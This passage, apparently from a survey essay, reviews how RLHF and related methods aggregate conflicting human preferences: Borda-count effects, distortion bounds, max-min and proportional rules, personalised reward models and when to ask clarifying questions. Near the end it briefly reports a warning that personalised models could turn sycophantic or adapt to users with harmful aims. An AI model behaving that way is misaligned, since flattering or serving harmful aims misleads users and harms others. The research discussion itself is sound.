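In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the advice of each of 25 models varies. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people per dilemma which action was preferable. Each model answered every dilemma 20 times at temperature one, with instructions to commit to one action. On dilemmas where people split evenly, a model's answers still agreed with one another more than 91 per cent of the time on average.

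Switching chatbots would not help much. When ten models from different families each gave one answer, agreement never fell below 83 per cent. If each model had chosen by tossing a coin, the larger side would have averaged about 62 per cent.

This is strong evidence of uniformity, but not that preference tuning caused it, since the study doesn't compare models before and after tuning. The models also don't always side with the majority. Where eight or more of the ten people agreed, even some of the strongest models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. In one case, a user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people recommended waiting, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. A model can consistently give a minority's answer if it already tended towards that answer before tuning or if its raters favour it.

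A tuned model that always gives the same opinion may still be able to report what share of people disagree. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) asked models to state the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. Tuned models were generally more accurate than their untuned counterparts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

### Whether matching shares is the right goal

Xiao and colleagues require preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste. These prompts are hard to separate from factual ones. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent of people choose a higher minimum wage and 10 per cent choose lower taxes on the wealthy. They would like a model to reflect that range of views. But whether a policy reduces inequality is partly a question of fact, and an answer's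 popularity is poor evidence that it is correct.

Even when preferences are purely a matter of taste, matching helps a minority less than its name suggests. The earlier drinks example shows this, if tastes are firm and the model doesn't know who is asking.

| | Always coffee | 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers who get their preferred answer | 100% | 70% |
| Tea drinkers who get their preferred answer | 0% | 30% |
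| All users who get their preferred answer | 70% | 58% |

Tea drinkers still get the majority's answer most of the time, and fewer people overall get the answer they want. Someone with several minority tastes gets a suitable answer even less often. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style. If 30 per cent of people shared each of these tastes, and the model independently matched each one in 30 per cent of its answers, only 2.7 per cent of its answers would suit that user on all three.

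The case for matching is stronger when people see several answers. Someone who asks for four suggestions has a 76 per cent chance of seeing tea at least once if tea's share is 30 per cent, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance if its share is 0.02 per cent. A collapsed model also produces poor candidates for the next preference dataset. Taubenfeld and colleagues mention social simulations and synthetic data as other uses that need the full range of human behaviour.

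For advice, they decline to recommend that an assistant draw its answers from the population's distribution, and note that users value consistency. A person who asks twice whether to confront a colleague gains little from opposite answers. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists alternatives such as showing several answers side by side or condensing them into a consensus statement.

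Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the decision may depend on whether customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that matched preferences would recommend one dish at random, with probabilities equal to the customers' shares, but an estimate of those shares would be more useful to the chain.

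## Giving groups their due in one model: average, max-min and proportional rules

Preference matching reflects how many people prefer each answer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, and 40 per cent prefer answer B, which is worth 5 to them. Neither group gains anything from the other's answer. A shared model that doesn't have information about who is asking must give everyone the same answer or mix of answers, and the best mix depends on whether the rule is average, max-min or proportional.

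| Rule | Share of A | Gain per supporter of A | Gain per supporter of B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average utility | 0% | 0 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Proportionality | 60% | 0.6 | 2 | 1.16 |
| Max-min, each group's best answer scaled to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| Max-min, unscaled | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Max-min rules maximise the gain of whichever group gains least. Without scaling, they have the odd effect of giving five-sixths of the answers to the group that cares less, because its members need more answers to gain as much. Scaling the value of each group's best answer to 1 makes the split 50/50, but ignores that B matters more to its supporters. Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two gains, also gives 50/50.

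*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends average utility on the ground that it follows from widely accepted axioms, but in this example it leaves 60 per cent of users with nothing.

### What comparisons leave out

A developer who wants to maximise average utility has to measure it, but comparisons record only which answer people pick. If 60 per cent of users prefer A and all users consistently pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the time whether B is worth 5 or 500 to its supporters.

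*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but low-income students may never find out how they could afford college.

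Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count. In this setting, Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is an answer's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common.

With two answers, the majority's choice has the higher Borda count. A third answer can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a poor answer, C. The 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

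| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores B highest, although A beats each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count. Here it helps the minority because raters saw C, not because B matters more to its supporters.

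Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking does match average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because information about the grant matters a great deal to a few students and hardly at all to the rest. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it uses.

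That proof assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. If they choose less consistently when they care less, their choices also reveal something about how strong their preferences are. Under Bradley-Terry choice, with a reward gap of 1 for supporters of A and 5 for supporters of B, A's supporters pick B 26.9 per cent of the time, while B's supporters almost never pick A. B then wins 55.9 per cent of comparisons. Even much stronger preferences for B would add little to this, since raising its supporters' reward gap to 50 would increase its win rate only to 56.1 per cent.

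### How much the average user can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, which is the highest average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves. In the example, always answering A gives a distortion of 2.0 / 0.6, or about 3.3.

Their guarantees cover the worst case. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that users follow Bradley-Terry choice with a sharpness s, which multiplies differences in utility. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

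(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)).

This is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.53 when s is 5. In the second case, even unlimited comparisons can't guarantee the average user more than about 39 per cent of the achievable utility.

In the worst case, a small minority strongly prefers one answer, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. If the group sizes make every comparison split evenly, it is impossible to tell from the data which answer the minority prefers.

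Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against the best possible opponent, achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high when choices are very consistent, and a limit on KL divergence can make it grow exponentially with s.

In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove the exponential growth, the error favours a tiny minority. Most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. The KL limit keeps the tuned model away from that answer. That leaves two others, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order, so the tuned model gives the one that only the minority likes. The example depends on raters seeing a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model produces. It is not known whether RLHF can perform this badly when the two mixes match.

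Low distortion protects the average user but not any particular group: with two answers, Nash learning can still ignore the minority.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose tuning a model for the worst-off group. They first ask how badly a model tuned on a single pooled reward can serve a group. Their measure, the alignment gap, compares this model with the best model for that group alone. It scores both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. Their result is

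alignment gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × beta² × L × D²),

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups. The constants λ, L and D depend on the model and on the features that the reward uses. The lower bound rises as the group's share shrinks, as its preferences become more distinctive, or as beta falls. The last step of the proof should square ε × (1 − η), which weakens the bound but leaves these tendencies intact.

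Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But in their proof, the "minority" is the group with the most distinctive preferences, which may not be the smallest. Their benchmark is a model made for one group alone. When groups disagree, no shared model can match that benchmark for every group, so the bound alone doesn't justify preferring max-min to a pooled reward.

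Max-min tuning needs a separate reward model for each group, but preference datasets often don't record who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore infer the groups with a procedure called expectation-maximization. The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model per group, and repeats two steps:

- Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
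- Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

In their test with two groups, the procedure had put everyone in the right group after four rounds.

Tuning then maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − beta × KL divergence from the starting model.

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the model to raise it.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the max-min rule on GPT-2, an early language model, with simulated users, 80 per cent of whom wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent of whom wanted short ones. A single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

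The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and three pairs of opposing tastes, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When supporters of one taste outnumbered the others by ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42.0 per cent of the minority's, which is below chance. When the groups were the same size, the figures were 66.8 and 70.4 per cent.

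The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each taste, preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's. In the last column, the first taste in each pair is the majority's.

| Taste | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a young pupil | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Written for an expert | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
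| Detailed | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min models on equal groups, so the middle column is the fair comparison. Max-min leads there by 1 to 8 percentage points, but with only 50 test prompts, chance could explain most of that lead. The low figures for minorities in the last column are more convincing because they appear in all three pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pooling harms minorities than that max-min helps them.

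### When the model knows the user's group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). (Its method is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) Ordinary DPO minimises a loss averaged over all comparisons. The loss is high when the model fails to favour the answers that people chose. The group-robust version minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. During training, it gives more weight to groups that have accumulated high losses, so their comparisons change the model more. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches the lowest possible value when only the model's last layer is trainable.

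Their method also includes the user's group in the prompt. In the 60/40 example, a model with this information could give A to one group and B to the other, with no conflict to settle. The method therefore determines which group's preferences the model learns best, not whose answer everyone receives.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the max-min rule on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss for the worst-served country and raised the model's accuracy there. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the worst served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. That would mean a small share of the data is not the only reason a model may serve a group badly. The test treated each country's most popular answer as the preference of the whole country, so minorities within a country had no influence.

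Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also let the mix of answers depend on the user's groups. Their method extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per user.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They compared outcomes for six overlapping groups, among them everyone, people of a certain age and people with children. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with an untrained, even mix of the four coffees. Nash learning, which trains one shared mix on everyone's comparisons, thus left the worst-off group further from its best outcome, on average, than no training did. The ratings came from real people, which makes this stronger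 evidence than simulated users could give. But the researchers generated the comparisons from the ratings, and chose the groups after looking at part of the data.

### Proportional shares without group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each answer's probability to match the share of people who rank it first, and they don't need to know who those people are. Anyone who ranks an answer first will choose it in every comparison. Its lowest win rate against any other answer, u, is therefore an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first. The rule gives each answer the probability

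u / (sum of u over all answers).

With only answers A and B, this gives exactly 60/40. Adding C, as in the Borda example, makes the lowest win rates 60, 40 and 0 per cent, so the result is still 60/40.

The rule is less accurate when many people have the same second choice. Suppose 40 per cent of users rank A first, 40 per cent rank B first, and both groups rank C second. The remaining 20 per cent rank C first and split evenly between A and B for second. The lowest win rates are 40 per cent for A and B and 60 per cent for C. The rule gives C 43 per cent of the output, more than twice its share of first choices, while A and B get 29 per cent each.

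Some error is unavoidable, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. With M possible answers, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proportional share. A proportional rule also cannot always give the answer that beats all the others, because groups that prefer other answers would then get nothing.

Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, comparing each film's share of the selection with its share of first choices. The film that did worst by this measure got 49 per cent of its proportional share under their rule and nothing under RLHF or Nash learning. But their rule chose less popular films, which won 60 per cent of comparisons against a film drawn at random, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF's choices.

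The gains were less consistent when they trained a small language model. On questions about favourite colours, their method gave the worst-served answer only 9 per cent of its proportional share, though DPO gave it practically none. For styles of answer, the worst-served style got 50 per cent of its share with their method and 38 per cent with DPO.

A developer can also apply proportionality across prompts. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) considers a developer who selects one response to each prompt as a training target. Half of the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Choosing the most popular response every time would satisfy only the half who prefer concise responses. Over six prompts, a proportional selection would instead include three concise responses, two detailed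 ones and one cautious one.

### Whether group size should count

Scaled max-min would still give B half of all answers if its supporters were 1 per cent of users instead of 40. Defenders can reply that this is the rule's purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which favours maximising the utility of the worst-off individual. But applying that principle to groups gives each member of a small group far more influence than each member of a large one.

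Ramesh and colleagues accept that max-min may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they offer a setting that trades the worst group's result against the average. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of rules that includes max-min as an extreme case. Applied to the 60/40 example with both groups' gains scaled to 1, a rule of this kind maximises

[0.6 × (share of A)^p + 0.4 × (share of B)^p]^(1/p).

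At p = 1 the result is A every time, as p approaches 0 it is 60/40, at p = −1 it is about 55/45, and as p falls without limit it approaches 50/50. Majority rule, proportionality and max-min differ here only in how much they favour the worse-off group.

*APPA* (2026) tests a compromise that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. On three small language models, it improved the result for the worst-off group by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging, and in most settings it kept overall alignment higher than max-min did.

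### Whether utilities are comparable

A max-min rule has to compare rewards between groups to find the worst-off one. But the zero point of each group's reward scale is arbitrary, as noted earlier, so moving it could change which group the algorithm treats as worst off.

One reply is to put all groups on a common scale, for example by setting each group's worst answer to 0 and its best to 1. Brodkey and colleagues instead take the best average utility that a fixed mix could give a group and divide it by what the group gets. Both approaches are reasonable, but they assume that every group's best outcome matters equally.

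Ramesh and colleagues compare losses instead of utilities, which avoids the problem of scale, but the lowest possible loss for a group depends on how much its members disagree. The lowest possible average loss is 0.67 for a group that splits 60 to 40 on every question and 0.33 for one that splits 90 to 10. A group with much internal disagreement may therefore keep receiving extra weight after the model has learned all it can about that group.

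### Who counts as a group

The methods of Brodkey and colleagues and of Ramesh and colleagues require a developer to name the groups in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues instead infer the groups from people's choices, which suits minority tastes better because these may not follow demographic lines. But this requires several comparisons from each person, since one is too few to sort users into groups, as Gölz and colleagues point out. Community Alignment has many comparisons per annotator, so it could be used to infer groups this way.

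The outcome under max-min also depends on how finely the developer divides the population. Suppose A's supporters split into people who want only version A1 and people who want only version A2. If the developer treats them as two groups, scaled max-min gives A1, A2 and B a third of the output each, so B's share falls from a half to a third.

Proportional rules avoid this choice, but they represent only the people who supplied the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors do not reflect society's preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) therefore proposes deciding explicitly whose feedback to collect with a limited budget.

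Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a method that needs no groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. The developer can judge an answer by a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.4 per cent when using the low score. The annotators in this test disagreed because they had different instructions, so the result may not carry over to people with different tastes.

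### Whether factions could exploit the rules

A rule that protects minorities may reward people for pretending to belong to one, but people can manipulate pooled rewards too. In the Borda example, suppose B's supporters actually prefer the answers in the order B, A, C. If they report this honestly, A wins with an average win rate of 80 per cent to B's 70 per cent. If they rank A last instead, A's rate falls to 60 per cent and B wins.

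Max-min with inferred groups could be more vulnerable to manipulation, because a few coordinated accounts that always choose alike might form their own group, which the rule would then protect as much as any other. Asking people how strongly they feel would not solve the problem, since people would gain by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous even when those preferences are sincere.

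*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kim and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, that a faction making up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2 of the output. For a faction of 10 per cent, that limit is 55 per cent, but the faction can come close to it only if nearly everyone else also likes its answer fairly well. If nobody else ever prefers that answer, the limit is 10 per cent.

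In the film test, when a single group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. The gain was less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional rule that leans slightly towards majority favourites.

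## Serving each user separately: personalisation and clarifying questions

The rules for a shared model divide its answers between groups because the model has no information about who is asking. A system that asks users what they want, or predicts it from their earlier choices, can give each of them a different answer.

Asking a clarifying question burdens the user. Suppose 90 per cent of users want answer A and the rest want B. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.2.

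| Policy | Users who want A | Users who want B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ask everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Guessing gives a higher average than asking, although it leaves a tenth of users with nothing. Among 100 users, asking makes 90 worse off by 0.2 and ten better off by 0.8. When only one detail is at stake, asking raises the average only if the question's burden on each user is less than the minority's share, here 0.1, so the burden must be lower for smaller minorities.

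A clarifying question is more valuable when one answer settles several details. If three details always go together and each is worth 1, guessing scores an average of 2.7 and asking scores an average of 2.8.

### A model of what users leave unsaid

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, build a mathematical model around such correlations. Their opening example is a request for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree. The user doesn't specify the kind of tree or the robot's colour, so the system fills them in from what it has learned about users in general.

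In the model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two clusters. Preferences start as all 0 in one cluster and all 1 in the other, and each then flips with probability p, which is below one half. The system has the sizes of the clusters and the value of p, but not the user's cluster. It asks about k details and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

n − k − B,

where B is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a right detail is worth.

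To maximise average utility, the system should infer the more likely cluster from the answers and fill in every remaining detail to match. When the clusters are the same size and n is greater than 2, asking one question is best at some values of p and asking none is best at others. A single answer almost always reveals the cluster when p is near zero, but reveals almost nothing when p is near one half.

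When one cluster contains 90 per cent of users and n is small, Park and colleagues find that it is best never to ask, whatever the value of p. Without flips, guessing is worth 0.9n on average. Asking one question settles all the details and leaves n − 1, which is better than guessing only if there are more than ten details. Flips make a single question even less useful. Once p exceeds 0.1, an answer typical of the minority is more likely to come from an unusual member of the majority, so the system should ignore it.

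### Giving more weight to inequality

Park and colleagues then replace average utility with the average of

U^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where U is a user's utility and γ sets how much inequality matters. This is the family of rules from the previous section, running from the plain average at γ = 0 to max-min as γ grows without limit. In the example with answers A and B, asking everyone becomes better than guessing once γ passes about 0.53.

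In the full model, a higher γ also makes the system hedge its guesses, filling in some details to suit one cluster and some to suit the other. When p is small, the best number of questions rises at first as γ grows, but with any flips at all it eventually falls back to zero. Asking more questions leaves fewer details to guess, which makes it more likely that every guess about a user is wrong and that user gets nothing. Asking about everything leaves everyone with n − n = 0. The variety of the outputs can also rise and then fall as γ grows, so a concern for equality doesn't guarantee more varied outputs.

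These results depend heavily on the penalty for each question. Park and colleagues tried a lower penalty, 0.3, using data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The system had to classify all ten kinds correctly by whether they were among a person's favourites, defined as their top two. A decision tree put the most informative questions first, and the system filled in the likeliest values for the questions it didn't ask. Four questions gave the highest average utility, but the best number was nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10.

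This is weaker support for asking questions than it seems. Since everyone has exactly two favourites, a system that asked nothing and marked all ten kinds as non-favourites would make two mistakes per person and give everyone a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions gives everyone 7, so no degree of concern for the worst-off can justify it. The test apparently left out this option because it always filled in the most likely values and never hedged as the theory recommends. A list with no favourites is useless to a diner, but the utility measure is at fault here because it gives as much credit for recognising a non-favourite as for finding a favourite.

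### Asking in practice

Without training to do so, some language models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to only 1.6 and 2.0 per cent of two kinds of deliberately vague requests. Two people who read 50 requests of each kind thought that at least 96 per cent of one kind and all of the other called for a question. Training can make models ask more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask for 84 per cent of vague and complete instructions combined.

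A system can also treat users differently. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) measures a question's value by the improvement its answer makes possible, including any better questions it leads to. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the system asks whenever it is less than 80 per cent confident of the answer. This spares most people a needless question, but a system that is 90 per cent confident about everyone will never ask, and the users it is wrong about will be those with the minority taste.

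Questions may also have a drawback that Park and colleagues leave out. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

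People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault that concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about. The questions led to recommendations that fitted people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. Still, it suggests that satisfaction scores will overstate how well an assistant that asks questions serves its users.

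### Learning a taste from a few comparisons

Personal preference models replace direct questions with comparisons. An early method is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed for language models and simulated robots. In the language tests it works from up to eight of a user's choices:

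- An encoder, a small neural network, turns the choices into a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that stands for the user's taste.
- The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the same output can have a different reward for each user.
- Training adjusts both networks to make the user's other choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry rule. A KL term can keep the distribution of z close to a common starting distribution.

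No one has to say which group a user belongs to. The table shows how often three kinds of reward model, all built on GPT-2, predicted choices correctly. The distributional model, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of scores.

| Test | Pooled reward | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, cats against dogs | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
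| Helpfulness or honesty (two users) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four qualities (four users) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

In the pets test, two groups of users agree that birds are best and rabbits worst, and disagree only about cats and dogs. The pooled model scores 95 per cent overall but does poorly on that one disagreement. In a simulation of a household robot, most users wanted a bowl put on the desk. The pooled reward favoured the desk for everyone, while VPL recovered each user's preference.

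Poddar and colleagues also use the spread of z to choose which comparisons to show a new user, since comparisons on which everyone agrees reveal nothing about a person's taste. The robot system performed as well with half as many comparisons when it picked the most informative ones. When the answers carried no information, VPL did about as well as the pooled model in these tests. But the researchers simulated all the users, and in the last two tests they kept only comparisons on which the users disagreed. Real people are less consistent and share more of their tastes.

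### Personal image generators

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) personalises an image generator, Stable Cascade, for real users from Pick-a-Pic. A vision-language model processes four of a user's choices, and its internal state is used as a summary of that person's taste. New layers feed this summary into the generator. Only these layers are trained, with a version of direct preference optimization, so one generator can serve all users.

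GPT-4o, shown the same four choices, judged which images each user would like. It chose the personalised image over Stable Cascade's in 83 per cent of cases for users in the training data and in 78 per cent for new users. Some of this gain may be unrelated to personal taste, because Stable Cascade had not had the same preference tuning.

*Personalize at Test Time* offers a better check on whether personalisation captures individual taste. It scores images on 50 visual dimensions, estimates how much weight each user gives to each, and then searches for starting noise that produces images to suit the user, without changing the generator. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, its images beat those of the unpersonalised generator 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for the method of Dang and colleagues and 55.7 per cent for adding a written profile to the prompt. Its images had no consistent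 advantage on general scores such as PickScore, so the gain probably reflects individual taste.

*PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, instead describes each user as a weighted mix of a fixed number of basic user types, and reports a 63.2 per cent win rate over Dang and colleagues' method. None of these results shows how users with unusual tastes fared. A mix of basic types could serve them poorly if no combination of the types matches their tastes.

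### Users unlike the majority

In studies of language models, personalisation does not reliably help people with rare preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared how well reward models predict the choices of people with common preferences and people with rare ones on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Majority | DSP: minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
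| No personalisation | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF, another personal method | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| More weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL did no better for minorities than a model with no personalisation. On DSP, both scored well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which suggests that they were predicting the majority's choices for people who did not share them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The loss adds up errors over all comparisons, so common preferences supply most of the training signal, and the model learns little about how to use the personal input when it indicates a rare preference.

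Their own method, PAFO, first trains a reward model on everyone's data and fine-tunes a copy on each minority's data. It then trains a single model to reproduce the judgements of whichever copy fits each user. The final model needs no group labels. Simply giving minority comparisons more weight achieved most of the improvement, though it lowered the majority's score on DSP by about two percentage points.

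Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalisation methods. They counted someone as a minority user if the majority vote matched that person's choices less than half the time. VPL adapted well to new users but was unfair to minority users, while training a separate reward model for each person was fair to minority users but adapted poorly to new ones. Personalisation also lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent.

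*P-GenRM* (2026), however, provides some evidence that small groups do not do noticeably worse on average. It sorts the people in PRISM into groups with between 18 and 930 examples each, and its accuracy was 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally and 65.3 per cent when every example did. PRISM's participants are real people, whereas Personal-LLM simulates its users. But a small group need not have unusual tastes, and an average over groups can hide one that the model serves badly.

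### Little history and extra effort

With few choices to go on, a personal model has to assume that a user is typical. *Personalize at Test Time* makes this explicit by writing each user's weights as

population weights + personal deviation,

with a penalty on the deviation. A user needs enough choices to outweigh the penalty. This is sensible statistics, and the method predicted 77 per cent of users' choices, compared with about 70 per cent for weights shared by everyone. But every user in the test had supplied more than 60 choices, 50 of which the researchers set aside for testing. Dang and colleagues left out 824 users who had fewer than four.

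Even a fair system requires more effort from people with unusual tastes. Suppose it initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to each user sharing the majority's taste, and people choose in line with their own taste 80 per cent of the time. Majority users get suitable outputs at once. A minority user must choose against the majority taste twice in a row before the system rates the minority taste as more likely, and four times in a row before that taste's probability reaches 90 per cent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model applies the same penalty per question to every user, ignoring differences in how hard people find it to answer.

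### Privacy and what the base model lacks

A personal model stores information that users may prefer to keep to themselves. Park and colleagues don't let their system ask about a user's cluster directly, partly because the cluster may reflect something private, such as the user's wealth. Yet the policy that maximises average utility works out the cluster from harmless-looking answers, so avoiding the direct question doesn't keep it private. Taste can also identify a person. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 300 users from summaries of a few of their choices, and the right person was among its top 16 guesses 90 per cent of the time. People with rare tastes are probably easier to identify.

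Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised model could become sycophantic or adapt to users with harmful aims. They suggest that designers should be able to exclude some topics from personalisation.

Finally, a personal layer can only work with what the base model can produce. In Dang and colleagues' method, as in ordinary tuning, the optimal model multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward / beta) and then rescales, but the reward is the user's own.

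Suppose the base model uses a certain style once in 10,000 images, and a user gives that style a reward 5 higher than everything else. At beta = 1, the style's share for this user rises to only 1.5 per cent, but at beta = 0.5 it reaches 69 per cent. Personalising can therefore make a very rare style common for a user who prefers it. But if the base probability is zero, it stays zero for every user at every beta. If a filter has removed all abstract paintings from the training data and the model has learned nothing like them from other sources, a user who loves them can't get them by making more comparisons.

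## Retraining on selected outputs: one taste, many rounds

Base models change too, and the outputs that people kept from one version can help train the next. Ferbach and colleagues study what happens when this continues for many rounds and everyone who does the choosing has the same taste. Each round of their retraining loop has three steps:

- The current model produces sets of K outputs.
- A user picks one output from each set by Bradley-Terry choice.
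- The next model learns to imitate the picked outputs, sometimes mixed with reference data such as the original human-made images.

The model only learns to imitate the selected outputs. It receives no rewards or rejected outputs, but repeated retraining still shifts it towards the users' taste, much as deliberate preference tuning would.

### Where the loop ends

Suppose there is no reference data and each new model reproduces the picked outputs exactly. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

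next average of exp(r) ≥ current average of exp(r) + [(K − 1) / K] × (variance of exp(r)) / (highest exp(r)).

With very large K, the rise is exactly the variance divided by the current average. In the earlier example, style A made up 80 per cent of outputs and had a reward 1 higher than style B. If the rewards are 1 and 0, exp(r) starts with an average of 2.37 and a variance of 0.47, so the first round raises the average by 0.20.

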